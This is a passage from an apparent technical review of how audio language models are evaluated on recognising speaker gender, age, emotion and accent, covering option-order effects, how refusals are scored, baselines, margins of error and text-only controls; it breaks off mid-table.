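| angry, happy, sad, neutral | angry | angry |
| happy, sad, neutral, angry | sad | happy |
| sad, neutral, angry, happy | sad | angry |
| neutral, angry, happy, sad | angry | angry |

Averaging the four answers gives a score of 0.5 in the first case and 0.75 in the second. A majority vote gives a tie in the first and the right answer in the second. Circular scoring gives a point only if all four answers are right, so the model gets 0 in both cases.

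The model is equally unsure in both cases, but averages 0.5 in one and 0.75 in the other. This is because rotation balances the position of each option but not the order within each pair: "angry" comes before "happy" in three of the four rotations. Full permutation uses all 24 possible orders and puts "angry" before "happy" in half of them, so the average would be 0.5 in both cases.

Testing different option orders takes *k* runs per question with cyclic permutation and *k*! with full permutation, where *k* is the number of options. A thousand four-option questions need 4,000 replies with cyclic permutation and 24,000 with full permutation. Each question using the seven emotion words in *AHELM* would need 7 or 5,040. A two-option gender question needs only two runs with either method, so there is little reason to skip them.

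Lin and colleagues used majority votes, and full permutation raised accuracy for all six models on both audio benchmarks. It also changed some rankings, with two pairs of models swapping places.

| Benchmark | Model | Original order | Cyclic | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 74.2% | 75.2% | 75.7% |
| MMAU | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 74.0% | 76.0% | 78.0% |
| MMAR | Voxtral-Mini | 44.1% | 49.2% | 49.9% |
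| MMAR | Phi-4-Multimodal | 43.2% | 48.6% | 51.5% |

The team regards full permutation as the most reliable estimate of what a model can do. However, part of the gain may come from voting itself, because combining several answers cancels out some random errors even in a model without position bias. For a user who asks only once, average accuracy across the orders better predicts how often the answer will be right. Evaluators who can run each question only a few times should still vary the order. Didenko and colleagues cite a comparison of language-model judges in which varying the order gave slightly better agreement with people than repeating the same order on the same budget.

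### Why a model declines to answer

These methods assume that the model answers the question, but some developers train their models to refuse certain questions about a speaker. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) distinguishes "ungrounded inference" from "sensitive trait attribution". Ungrounded inference means drawing conclusions that the sound alone cannot support, and the card's examples include race, intelligence and gender identity. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse these questions. Sensitive trait attribution covers traits that the sound could plausibly reveal, such as accent or nationality. For these, the model should give a hedged answer, for example that the speaker sounds British, judging from the recording.

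The reasons are potential harms to the speaker, including bias, surveillance and worse service for some groups. By this reasoning, a model that refuses on a gender benchmark is working as intended. OpenAI's test found that the released model responded as intended 84% of the time, up from 60% for an early version, so some inconsistency was to be expected. The card's examples do not include age or emotion in either category.

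OpenAI's newer *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) covers the voice models introduced in July 2026. Testers tried to get these models to identify speakers and sensitive traits, but the card gives no scores for either. Anyone planning an accent benchmark would have to test whether the models answer its questions.

Independent tests of GPT-4o only partly match its 2024 system card. In *A Preliminary Exploration with GPT-4o Voice Mode*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that the model did well on accent tasks and about as well as Qwen2-Audio on emotion, but declined to classify age. It also refused speaker verification far more often on some datasets than on others. The team suggests that the instructions or the sound quality caused the difference.

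Refusals can also come from a misreading of the question. *HalluAudio* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false answers about audio, includes the question "What does the female say in the recording?" for a clip with no female speaker. GPT-4o replied that it could not identify specific speakers, though the question did not require this. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Phi-4-Multimodal replied that they had not received the audio. A failed upload would produce the same reply, so evaluators should check that the clip reached the model before counting such replies as refusals.

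### Detecting and scoring refusals

Lin, Yang and colleagues detected refusals by searching for words such as "sorry" and "apologize" and, separately, by asking a small language model whether the reply was a refusal. The language model wrongly flagged many replies on a task that called for speech output, because it received only text.

A reply can also contain neither a refusal nor an answer. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* reports a study in which OpenAI's gpt-audio replied to an open question about age without refusing on 34.5% of attempts, but none of those replies contained an age. A program that counted every non-refusal as an answer would have recorded a response rate of about a third instead of zero.

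The judge in *HearSay Benchmark* (2026), a privacy test, first checks whether a reply is a refusal and assesses its accuracy only if it is not. Its instructions count "I cannot determine" as a refusal on privacy or safety grounds. But a model could also give that reply because the recording was too noisy, and a benchmark of ability should separate the two cases when the wording distinguishes them.

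How a benchmark scores refusals can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models, P and Q, each get 100 balanced questions about speaker gender. P answers all of them, and Q answers only 40.

| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Right, wrong, refused | 80, 20, 0 | 38, 2, 60 |
| Score if refusals count as errors | 80% | 38% |
| Score if the evaluator drops refusals | 80% | 95% |
| Score with half a point per refusal | 80% | 68% |

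Counting refusals as errors measures how useful the model is to someone who needs an answer, while dropping them measures how far to trust the answers it gives. Giving half a point for each refusal credits Q with the average it would earn by guessing on those questions. None of the three methods measures how well Q can recognise gender, because its score could have been anywhere from 38% to 98% if it had answered every question.

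Leaving refusals out of the score can be especially misleading when a model declines the hard questions and answers the easy ones. *ESCUCHA* (López, Ayala and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of Spanish speech, also gave its questions to text-only language models without the recordings. Gemma-4-31B refused 53% of the questions and Gemma-4-12B refused 32%, often asking for the audio. *ESCUCHA* counted each refusal as an error, so the two models scored 23.8% and 19.5% overall. Another text-only model, Qwen3-4B, scored 41.0%.

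Excluding its refusals would have raised Gemma-4-31B's score to roughly 50%, ahead of Qwen3-4B and level with most of the models that received the audio. Without the recordings, the model probably answered mainly when the wording of the question hinted at the answer. But counting its refusals as errors understates how much the wording reveals. Prompting every text-only model to guess would give a fairer measure.

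Refusals may also be more common for some speakers than for others. *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (2026) reports "null" predictions separately for each group of 120 Common Voice clips. On age, 44.2% of Phi-4's outputs for speakers in their forties were null, compared with none of Gemini's. Phi-4's accuracy for this group was 6.7%, and excluding the null outputs would raise it only to 12%. Refusals therefore explain little of Phi-4's poor result, but an evaluator could not tell this from the accuracy alone.

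Some answers are missing for reasons unrelated to the model. In one part of the child-safety study, a request limit made most attempts from a batch of 200 students fail, and a second batch of 50 was run twice. The early version of the paper reported 45.3% on a question about whether speakers were over 13. Removing duplicates and weighting the batches properly lowered the result to 41.3%.

### The same model in different papers

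Studies differ widely on how often GPT-4o refuses to classify a speaker's age. Lin, Yang and colleagues found that it declined the task. In the child-safety study, the preview version of GPT-4o's audio service refused an age question on none of the clips in one set of recordings and on 6.8% in another. The two studies used different recordings and prompts, and may have used different versions of GPT-4o. The child-safety study also tested gpt-audio, but on other recordings, so it doesn't attribute the difference between gpt-audio and the preview version to the service itself.

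Gender results for Phi-4 also seem to conflict. *AU-Harness* (Nguyen, Surapaneni and colleagues, 2025) reports 50.5% on a task that its main results table calls only "IEMOCAP". The software includes both an emotion and a gender task from that corpus, but this one was probably gender, because several weaker models scored close to 50%. In the bias study on Common Voice, Phi-4 scored only 21.9% on gender. It labelled no men correctly, calling 67% of them female and giving no usable prediction for the rest.

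Both results may reflect a tendency to answer "female". A model that always answers "female" scores about 50% on a balanced test, and less if many of its replies contain no answer. If the 21.9% averages men and women equally, Phi-4 correctly identified only about 44% of the women. Since it never answered "male" for a man, most of its other replies for women were probably null too.

The same table in *AU-Harness* gives a score of 1.9% for a cascade of Whisper and the language model GPT-oss-20B. If the question was about gender, guessing would have scored about 50%. The language model most likely replied that it could not tell from a transcript. Another cascade scored 30.2%, perhaps only because its language model guessed more often. The score for GPT-4o-mini-audio is missing because of content filtering by Microsoft's Azure service, which hosted the model.

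The same benchmark can be scored in different ways. Yang and colleagues used GPT-4 to match replies on AIR-Bench, but *AHELM* scores the benchmark's music questions by exact match. *AHELM* also reports that some open models ignored instructions about reply format. For example, Qwen2.5-Omni added explanations when told to give only an emotion word. Exact matching marks such a reply wrong even if the emotion is right.

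The wording and language of the prompt also affect results. *HearSay* gives the model the role of "Forensic Vocal Profiler" and asks for its "best inference", which probably produces fewer refusals than a plain question. In *SEA-SpeechBench*, scores were up to 41 percentage points lower with prompts in low-resource languages such as Burmese and Tamil than with English prompts. A score from a single prompt may therefore misstate a model's ability by more than the difference between two models' scores.

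### Toolkits and what to report

Evaluation toolkits reduce these differences by running many models and benchmarks through the same code. In AU-Harness, by Nguyen and colleagues, a configuration file sets the prompt, the scoring method and the number of retries for failed requests. In the team's speed test on 500 emotion clips from MELD, AU-Harness processed 3.32 clips a second and AudioBench, an older toolkit, processed 0.34. At those rates, running a thousand four-option questions in all 24 option orders would take about two hours with AU-Harness and 20 with AudioBench.

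Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that a shared prompt does not remove a model's sensitivity to wording, and that results can vary between runs even with fixed settings. They used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and note that they obtained their results before the service was discontinued. A different judge may give the same replies different scores.

A report on a run should therefore state at least the following:

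- The exact version of the model, the service that hosted it and the dates of the run.
- The full prompt, including any system prompt, and its language.
- The audio format, any change in volume and the length limits.
- The temperature, the token limit and the number of tries per question.
- The way the team ordered the options, and the method for combining answers if it used several orders.
- The matching rules, or the judge's version and prompt, with its agreement with people on replies from each type of model.
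- The numbers of right, wrong, refused, unreadable and failed replies for each class.

Publishing the raw replies, as the *AHELM* team does, lets other researchers apply a different matcher or refusal rule without running the models again.

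## Reading an accuracy figure

A model that scores 66% on a gender test may distinguish men's voices from women's fairly well or hardly at all, depending on how many of the clips were of men and how often the model answered "male". Many results tables omit both numbers.

### Baselines and averages

Suppose a gender test has 100 clips, and a model answers as follows.

| | Answered "male" | Answered "female" | Total |
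|---|---|---|---|
| Clips of men | 58 | 12 | 70 |
| Clips of women | 22 | 8 | 30 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The model is right on 58 + 8 clips, so its accuracy is 66%. Chance level is 1/k for k options, or 50% here, so 66% looks respectable.

The majority baseline is the accuracy of always giving the most common correct answer, which equals that answer's share of the clips. Here it is 70%, so a program that always answered "male" would beat the model by four percentage points.

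The prediction-marginal baseline takes the model's own habits into account. Let qᵢ be the share of the model's answers that name class i. The baseline is

Σ pᵢqᵢ = 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62

This is the accuracy to expect if someone assigned the model's 80 "male" and 20 "female" answers to the clips at random. The model's accuracy is only four points higher, so the audio improved it very little. Cohen's kappa, the two-rater version of the statistic for emotion labels, uses the same sum as its expected agreement. Here kappa is (0.66 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62), or about 0.11.

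Balanced accuracy is the accuracy for each class, averaged over the classes. If class i has nᵢ clips and the model gets cᵢ of them right, it is

(1/k) Σ cᵢ/nᵢ = (58/70 + 8/30) / 2 = 54.8%

Macro-F1 also averages over classes, but it penalises a model for naming a class too often. If the model gives answer i a total of mᵢ times, then

F1ᵢ = 2cᵢ / (nᵢ + mᵢ)

F1 combines recall, the share of a class's clips that the model labelled correctly, with precision, the share of the model's answers for that class that were right. F1 is 116/150, or 77.3%, for men and 16/50, or 32%, for women, an average of 54.7%.

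On a test with k classes, a model that ignores the recordings has an expected balanced accuracy of exactly 1/k, however uneven the labels are and whichever answers it gives most often. On a large test, its macro-F1 is at most about 1/k, and well below that if it always gives the same answer. Plain accuracy has no such fixed reference point, which is the main reason to report balanced accuracy or macro-F1 alongside it. Plain accuracy is still the right measure for someone whose users have the same mix of voices as the test.

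### Thirty-one per cent on the accent test

Kimi-Audio scored 31.2% on the accent test by Cui and colleagues, which has three large classes and a fourth, "Europe", with 71 clips. That is about six points above the 25% expected from random guessing, but only 0.2 points above the 31.0% a model would get by always answering "United States English".

The table shows what several strategies would score on these clips.

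| Strategy | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess among all four accents | 25.0% | 25.0% | 23.5% |
| Always answer "United States English" | 31.0% | 25.0% | 11.8% |
| Guess among the three large classes | 31.0% | 25.0% | 24.1% |
| Get the three large classes right, call every European English | 92.9% | 75.0% | 72.4% |

Since the three large classes are almost the same size, any blind mixture of them is expected to score 31.0%. Kimi-Audio's result is therefore equally consistent with always giving the same answer and with spreading guesses across these three classes. The same is true of GLM-4-Voice, at 32.4%, and DiVA, at 32.5%. Qwen2-Audio scored 29.0%, about what a blind model would get if it answered "Europe" 8% of the time.

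None of this proves that these models cannot recognize accents. A model that answered "Europe" for most voices might correctly label 61 of the 71 European clips but only 251 of the other 929. Its accuracy would also be 31.2%, but its balanced accuracy would be about 42%. Accuracy for each class would settle the question.

Qwen2.5-Omni scored 45.3%, while no blind strategy can be expected to beat 31.0%. Its balanced accuracy could be anywhere from 36.5%, if it got every European speaker wrong, to 55.9%, if it got them all right. Even the lower figure is well above 25%, so the model picks up something about accent.

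### How much a score varies by luck

Whether 31.2% differs from 31.0% depends on how much the score would move with another set of clips. Give each question 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model has probability *a* of being right, that score has a variance of *a*(1 − *a*). Averaging *n* independent questions divides the variance by *n*, so the standard error of the accuracy is

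SE = √(*a*(1 − *a*) / *n*)

About 95% of the time, the measured accuracy falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy *a*. For 1,000 questions and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is √(0.25/1000), or 1.58 points, so the margin is 3.1 points either way. Near 90%, the margin shrinks to 1.9 points. Kimi-Audio's interval on the accent test runs from about 28% to 34%, which is too wide to show whether it differs from the majority baseline or how it ranks against DiVA, GLM-4-Voice or Qwen2-Audio.

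Balanced accuracy usually has a wider margin of error than plain accuracy, because a small class counts as much as a large one. If a model were right half the time on every accent, the margin would be 3.8 points for balanced accuracy and 3.1 for plain accuracy. On a thousand-clip age test with the same mix of age bands as Common Voice English 25.0, the margin for balanced accuracy would be about 7.5 points, nearly all of it due to the dozen clips from the oldest speakers.

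The formula assumes that the questions are independent, which they are not if speakers repeat. A model that gets a woman's age wrong in one clip will probably get it wrong in another clip of her. Suppose every speaker contributes *m* clips, and let ρ be the correlation between the model's results on two clips from the same speaker. The variance of the number of correct answers per speaker is then 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent clips, and the margin grows by the square root of that factor.

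| 1,000 clips from | Correlation ρ | Factor for the variance | Margin near 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 speakers | any | 1 | 3.1 points |
| 100 speakers | 0.3 | 3.7 | 6.0 points |
| 100 speakers | 1 | 10 | 9.8 points |
| 6 speakers | 0.1 | 17.6 | 13 points |

The last row is close to the situation with clips from *Friends*, where a handful of actors supply everything and even a weak correlation matters a lot. With only six speakers, the formula is rough, and the test measures performance only on those six people. Evaluators can avoid estimating ρ by using a bootstrap over speakers. A program repeatedly draws speakers at random with replacement, keeps all of their clips and recomputes the score. The spread of the recomputed scores gives the margin.

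Comparing two models on the same clips takes less data, because only the clips on which they disagree matter. Suppose that, out of 1,000 clips, only model X is right on 60 and only model Y is right on 30. X leads by 3.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.9 points, so the lead is probably real even though the two models' separate intervals overlap. The calculation needs both models' answers to every question, which is another reason to publish the raw replies.

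### A surprising leader on age

In the 2024 results for AIR-Bench, NExT-GPT had the highest score of eight systems on speaker age, at 62.4%. But it scored between 23% and 29%, about what guessing would give, on 13 of the benchmark's 17 four-option tasks, so it seems unlikely that it was the best of the eight at judging age.

The obvious explanation to check is that the model gives every clip the same answer. A model that ignores the voice has an expected accuracy of Σ pᵢqᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of clips in age band i and qᵢ is the share of the model's answers that name that band. This sum can't exceed the largest pᵢ, so such a model can be expected to reach 62.4% only if one band contains about 62% of the clips. Allowing for luck, the band would need at least 59%.

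Yang and colleagues give no count per band, but Common Voice's own figures allow a rough test. If AIR-Bench had the same mix of clips as English 25.0, the youngest band would hold 47.8% of them, and always choosing that band would fall almost 15 points short. The youngest band's share of speakers is 57.5%. This is the better guide because the official test sets favour people who recorded little, so their mix should be closer to the mix of speakers. The remaining five-point gap is small enough that it could come from AIR-Bench's use of an older release.

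Other results also suggest that the age bands are uneven in size. The cascade of Whisper and GPT-4, in which GPT-4 received only a transcript, scored 41.1% on age. With sentences as neutral as Common Voice's, a system working from text alone can do this well only if one band holds roughly 40% of the clips or more. BLSP and SALMONN, which scored about 30% or less on many other tasks, reached 51.2% and 48.7% on age.

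The team shuffled the options, so a model that always answered "A" would score about 25% on age too. To reach 62.4%, NExT-GPT would have had to favour the words "teens to twenties" wherever they appeared. However, the sample age question in the paper lists the bands from youngest to oldest, an order a random shuffle would produce only once in 24 times. If many released questions have that order, a habit of answering "A" would explain both the 62.4% on age and the 25% elsewhere.

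A fixed answer is therefore a likely but unproven explanation. Counting how often each band is the correct answer in the released file, which EvalScope scores by plain accuracy, would test this in a few seconds. If the largest band has around 620 clips, NExT-GPT's lead is not evidence that it used the audio, whereas a largest band of 480 would mean that it did.

### Gender scores below 50%

Two scores on AIR-Bench's gender task are even stranger, because the task has only two options. The Whisper and GPT-4 cascade scored 21.9%, and GLM-4-Voice scored 23.9% in Cui and colleagues' tests. (Phi-4 also scored 21.9% on gender in the Common Voice bias study, but the match is a coincidence.) On 1,000 or more questions, a model that guessed at random would rarely score more than about three points below 50%.

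Part of the shortfall could come from models giving the same answer every time on a test set with uneven numbers of men and women. If a third of the speakers were women, always answering "female" would score 33%. The actual mix may be close to that. In the 2024 results, PandaGPT scored 66.5% on gender and BLSP 33.2%, which add up to 99.7%, as they would if PandaGPT nearly always named the more common gender and BLSP the rarer one. The source datasets give a similar estimate. About 77% of Common Voice speakers with a male or female label are men, and if the *Friends* clips are evenly divided, men make up about 62% of the whole set.

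But a fixed answer cannot then score much less than 33%, so it cannot by itself explain scores of 21.9% or 23.9%. Some replies must have contained no usable answer. If the cascade guessed evenly whenever it answered, it answered 44% of the questions. If it always named the rarer gender, it answered 66%. So at least a third of its replies contained no usable answer. A language model given only a transcript has good reason to reply that it cannot tell the speaker's gender, and other systems that effectively had only the words scored almost as low. When Cui and colleagues fed their voice vectors to an untrained language model, it scored 28.5% on gender, compared with 88.6% after training.

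GLM-4-Voice's accent score suggests that the problem is specific to the gender question. If the marking program had failed to read half of the model's replies in general, a model that couldn't recognise accents would have scored at most about 16% on the accent test, but GLM-4-Voice scored 32.4%. Refusals are therefore the most likely explanation. A matching error that swapped "male" and "female" would also fit, since it would turn a score of 76% into 24%. The number of refused and unreadable replies would distinguish these explanations.

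A paper can also attribute low scores like these to the wrong model. The *Covo-Audio Technical Report* (2026), from Tencent, lists 21.9% on gender for "GPT-4o Audio". That figure and the other four in its row (96.8%, 59.5%, 41.1% and 30.0%) are identical to those of the 2024 cascade of Whisper and GPT-4. The row is almost certainly a copy of the cascade's results under a new name, so it is not evidence of how well GPT-4o recognizes gender.

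### Scores on AIR-Bench in 2026

The table gives AIR-Bench scores that developers published in 2026.

| Model | Gender | Age | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 64.7% | 23.1% | 48.2% |
| Kimi-Audio | 75.9% | 60.5% | 61.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 89.8% | 44.8% | 54.8% |
| TextPro-SLM-7B | 88.6% | 64.9% | 60.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.7% | 34.1% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 91.1% | 36.9% | 62.2% |
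| Covo-Audio | 91.5% | 70.9% | 72.3% |
| JoyAI-Talker | 98.2% | 77.3% | none |

*JoyAI-Talker* (August 2026), a report on a voice agent, gives the highest figures for gender and age but tests emotion on a different benchmark. The top scores call for some caution because Covo-Audio, like TextPro-SLM, trained on corpora that AIR-Bench draws on, in its case Common Voice and MELD. Even if no test clip was in the training data, a model trained on Common Voice's age labels has learned how often each age band occurs there, which helps on a test with the same imbalance.

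In the age column, Gemini 2.5 Pro also scores surprisingly low, almost 30 points behind NExT-GPT. If more than half the clips are in the youngest band, always naming that band would beat both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Omni. These two models may still be better at recognizing age than a fixed answer would suggest. A model that tends to slightly overestimate the age of people in their late twenties would put many of them in "thirties to forties" and score poorly on the most common class, while doing well on the others. Balanced accuracy would show whether that happened.

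Averages in these tables may not cover the same tasks. The Covo-Audio report averages its own model over five tasks, including speaker counting, but averages Gemini 2.5 Pro over the four for which it lists a score. On those four tasks, Covo-Audio would average 83.5% instead of the printed 80.9%, so the mismatch puts the report's own model at a disadvantage. Matching scores in different papers may also not be independent evidence. The scores for Qwen2-Audio in the Covo-Audio report match those of Cui and colleagues to the decimal, which suggests that both took them from the same source.

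### Gender and age on other benchmarks

Qwen2-Audio's accuracy at recognising speaker gender depends heavily on the test. It scores 64.7% on AIR-Bench's gender task, which may be close to the result of always naming the more common gender. On FLEURS, a set of recordings of read sentences, *Emilia2* (2026) reports 91.9% for the same model across nine languages. Two small classifiers built for the purpose got 93.6% and 93.8%. So the model can recognise gender, and something about AIR-Bench's clips, prompts or matching lowered its score there.

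*SEA-SpeechBench* measures gender recognition by macro-F1, averaged over its datasets. With English prompts, Qwen3-Omni scored 95.8%, Kimi-Audio 92.7%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 92.5% and Qwen2-Audio 91.9%. With prompts in Southeast Asian languages, Qwen3-Omni scored only 65.4% on the same voices. GPT-4o's 59.4% probably includes refusals, since it declined 89.5% of the questions on a related speaker-matching task. The smallest Gemma-3n model scored 11.5%. The data is balanced enough that always giving the same answer would score at least 27%, so most of that model's replies must have been unusable.

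Age results on the same benchmark are far weaker. The options are teens, adults aged 20 to 59 and seniors, and the benchmark keeps the uneven mix of ages in the source data because balancing it would have meant discarding many clips. On average, the labels are about as uneven as a 15–70–15 split. Always answering "adult" on such a split would give 70% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 27.5%, and no strategy that ignores the audio can be expected to exceed a macro-F1 of 33.3%. The best model, Qwen3-Omni, reached 39.6%, about six points above that limit.

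*Personalization Without Stereotyping* (October 2026) tested eight speech models and also found gender considerably easier than age. Audio Flamingo 3, Qwen2.5-Omni, Step-Audio 2, Voxtral and DeSTA2.5 had trouble with elderly speakers, while Audio Flamingo Next and MOSS-Audio had trouble with young adults. Two models with opposite weaknesses could get the same overall accuracy on one test and different accuracies on another with a different mix of ages.

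### Emotion and the neutral answer

*VocalAffectBench* (August 2026) has 280 clips, 40 for each of seven emotions. Because the classes are equal in size, accuracy and balanced accuracy are the same, and chance is 14.3%. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored highest with 44.3%, followed by Hume's voice-analysis service with 38.0%, Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus with 37.9%, Voxtral Small with 34.3%, Inworld's voice profile with 28.6% and GPT-Realtime-2 with 27.9%. The margin of error on the top score is ±5.8 points, so the second, third and fourth systems are too close to rank.

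The benchmark also reports how often the six systems named each emotion. Each had 240 chances to be right, 40 for each system.

| Emotion | Times named | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 761 | 76.2% | 24.0% |
| Happy | 247 | 40.8% | 39.7% |
| Sad | 247 | 38.3% | 37.2% |
| Angry | 149 | 38.3% | 61.7% |
| Disgusted | 129 | 22.1% | 41.1% |
| Surprised | 100 | 15.0% | 36.0% |
| Fearful | 46 | 15.0% | 78.3% |

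The systems answered "neutral" 45% of the time, more than three times as often as that was the correct answer. This is mostly why their recall on neutral clips is high. They rarely answered "fearful", but were usually right when they did. Gemini 3.5 Flash recognised one out of 40 surprised clips (2.5%).

Equal class sizes keep the habit of answering "neutral" from inflating total accuracy. The six systems together were right on 35% of the clips. If half the clips had been neutral and recall for each emotion had stayed the same, the total would have been 52%. A corpus of ordinary conversation has many neutral turns, so it raises total accuracy in the same way.

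Always answering "neutral" on the emotion task in *SEA-SpeechBench* would score about 19%, compared with 11.1% for guessing at random among the nine options. This is because six of the seven source datasets contain only five emotions in nearly equal numbers, the other contains seven, and all of them include neutral. With English prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 19.5%, GPT-4o 17.0% and Qwen3-Omni 15.9%. Only Kimi-Audio scored far higher, at 36.9%. The other models' scores are not evidence that they did better than always answering "neutral", though they do not prove that the models actually did this.

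### Why gender runs ahead

Accuracy is higher for gender than for the other attributes partly because its chance level is higher. A fairer comparison divides the gain over the baseline by the largest possible gain, (accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline). One team has reported scores for Qwen2.5-Omni on all four attributes.

| Attribute | Accuracy | Chance level | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
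| Gender | 89.8% | 50% | 80% |
| Emotion | 54.8% | 25% | 40% |
| Accent | 45.3% | 25% | 27% |
| Age | 44.8% | 25% | 26% |

The lead remains after this correction and with stricter baselines. If two thirds of the gender clips are of men, the model achieved about 70% of the possible gain over always answering "male", compared with 21% for accent over its majority baseline of 31.0%.

Gender is probably easier because adult men and women differ a lot in pitch and vocal tract size, and almost any representation of the sound keeps these differences. Training experiments support this. Shi, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs to Hear Who Spoke What*, fine-tuned several versions of a speech model on a mix of tasks, so their results indicate what a model can learn rather than what it does zero-shot, without that training. A version whose audio encoder started from random values still reached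 97.4% on gender but only 51.7% on emotion. Adding a training stage on labels such as speaker identity and emotion raised emotion to 72.3% and gender to 98.1%.

Age has no such natural boundary. The best version by Shi and colleagues missed a speaker's age by 6.8 years on average. If its errors follow a bell curve, as assumed for Common Voice's bands, it would choose the right 20-year band only about 66% of the time, or somewhat more because the youngest and oldest bands have a neighbour on only one side. Scores of 65% to 77% on AIR-Bench therefore roughly match or exceed what one would expect from a system trained to estimate age.

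Accent accuracy is low partly because classes such as "Europe" mix different accents, and partly because models easily lose the cues to accent. When Cui and colleagues removed the training step that made their encoder preserve the sound of the voice, gender accuracy fell from 88.6% to 77.7%, still far above chance. Accent accuracy fell from 45.1% to 32.2%, within the margin of error of the score a model would get by always naming the same country.

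## Checking whether the model heard the voice or read the words

A model can score well on questions about a speaker without using the voice, because the spoken words or the wording of the options may reveal the answer. Balanced accuracy does not detect this. Researchers check by withholding the sound, or by using recordings in which the words and the voice suggest different answers. Withholding the sound is easier because it needs only the test's existing clips and questions.

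### The transcript on its own

Yang and colleagues tested a cascade of Whisper and GPT-4 on AIR-Bench's speech questions, in which GPT-4 received only a transcript of the audio. On emotion, the cascade scored 59.5% and the best audio model, Qwen-Audio Turbo, scored 60.0%. The margin of error on each score is two to three points, so the voice gave the audio model no measurable advantage.

| Task | Cascade | Best audio model | Chance level |
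|---|---|---|---|
| Language spoken | 96.8% | 95.9% | 25% |
| Intent of a spoken command | 87.7% | 77.8% | 25% |
| Finding a named item in the speech | 69.8% | 71.2% | 25% |
| Emotion | 59.5% | 60.0% | 25% |
| Number of speakers | 30.0% | 54.3% | 25% |
| Gender | 21.9% | 82.5% | 50% |

In these results, emotion recognition looks like a task about words. The clips come from scenes in IEMOCAP and *Friends*, where the lines often hint at the emotion. CREMA-D's twelve fixed sentences would have given the cascade almost no clues to the emotion.

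This is stronger evidence about the questions than about Qwen-Audio Turbo. Suppose two systems are each right on 600 of 1,000 clips. If both relied on the words, they would mostly be right on the same clips. If one relied on tone and its successes were unrelated to the other's, both would be right on about 360 clips and exactly one of them on about 480. The published totals fit either case, so a clip-by-clip comparison is needed to distinguish them. Billa adds that the cascade should contain the same language model as the audio model, because otherwise the two may differ in how well they reason about text. GPT-4 was probably the stronger language model here, which may have raised the cascade's score.

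The cascade's 2024 score is still competitive. Of the models whose developers published AIR-Bench emotion scores in 2026, only Covo-Audio, which was trained on MELD, beat it by more than three points. A score of about 60% on this task is therefore weak evidence that a model can judge tone of voice.

### The question on its own

An even simpler control leaves out the transcript as well, so the model receives only the question and the options. If it still does well, the text of the test reveals some of the answers.

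In *All That Glitters Is Not Audio*, Foo, Yang and colleagues (2026) call this effect the text prior. They ran eight audio language models on three general audio benchmarks (MMAU, MMAR and MMAU-Pro), which include music and everyday sounds as well as speech. Each model answered every question with and without the recording. The team also tested each model's text backbone, the language model its developers started from.

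They left the audio out. Some earlier researchers had substituted a silent clip, but silence is still an input, and earlier work had found that it can change a model's answers for reasons unrelated to the question.

Their measure is the text-prior rate, the accuracy without audio divided by the accuracy with it. The table gives averages over the eight models. The last column is an additional calculation from the same figures, explained below.

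| Benchmark | With audio | Without audio | Text backbone | Chance level | Text-prior rate | Share of the gain over chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU | 68.6% | 44.6% | 37.4% | 25.0% | 65.1% | 45% |
| MMAR | 56.5% | 34.2% | 30.4% | 25.0% | 60.5% | 29% |
| MMAU-Pro (multiple choice) | 50.0% | 36.0% | 29.5% | 25.9% | 72.1% | 42% |

The models kept 60–72% of their score without any audio. One MMAU question is about the source of a "moo" sound, which anyone can answer from the question alone. Without audio, the models also scored higher than their text backbones. Foo and colleagues conclude that training on audio strengthened the text prior. A plausible reason is that the models had trained on similar questions and learned which kinds of option tend to be right.

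However, the text-prior rate makes the problem look larger than it is, because it counts guessing as retained performance. If a model scores 90% on a gender test with the recordings and 50% without them, its text-prior rate is 56%, even though the questions reveal nothing about the answers. Subtracting chance from both scores before dividing corrects for this. For MMAU, the result is (44.6 − 25) / (68.6 − 25), or 45%, which is still high for a benchmark of listening.

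None of the three benchmarks concentrates on speaker attributes. Speech questions depended on the recording more than the other multiple-choice questions did, and removing the audio lowered the models' speech scores by 25 to 28 points. On a test of gender, age, emotion or accent with a fixed list of options, a model run without audio should score no higher than the majority baseline. If it scores higher, the builder should look for flaws in the options, such as distractors that a language model made by altering the correct answer.

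A test can pass this check and still be partly answerable from the transcript. The emotion options in AIR-Bench are only names of emotions, so they contain no hint about a particular clip, yet the cascade reached 59.5% once it had the transcript. Test makers therefore need both controls.

The team also cut each clip into two to five equal parts and asked the question about each part separately. Of the questions that a model could answer only with audio, just 3.0–4.2% could not be answered from any single part. This criterion is lenient, because the model has to be right on only one part. Even with only two parts, a model that guessed among four options would be right at least once 44% of the time. The result matters less for speaker attributes, since a good question about gender may well be answerable from one second of speech.

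### Neutral words, matching words and no words

Withholding the sound shows whether a question needs the voice. To test what a model does when it has both voice and words, researchers vary how the two relate. LISTEN, the emotion benchmark by Chen and colleagues, has 7,939 questions in four conditions.

- In 3,428 questions, the words are neutral and the voice expresses an emotion. An actor might say "Kids are talking by the door" angrily.
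- In 3,155 questions, the words and the voice express the same emotion.
- In 381 questions, they conflict. These clips are sarcastic lines from television, such as "You're right, the party's fantastic", spoken in anger.
- In 975 questions, the clip has no words, only sounds such as laughter or sighs.

Except in the wordless condition, the model gets the transcript, the recording, or both. The correct answer can change with the input. For the line about the kids, it is "neutral" when the model has only the transcript and "anger" when it has the recording. Chen and colleagues tested six models, but Qwen3-Instruct takes only text, so the results on sound cover the other five.

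Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest overall average.

| Condition | Transcript | Recording | Both | Majority baseline for the recording |
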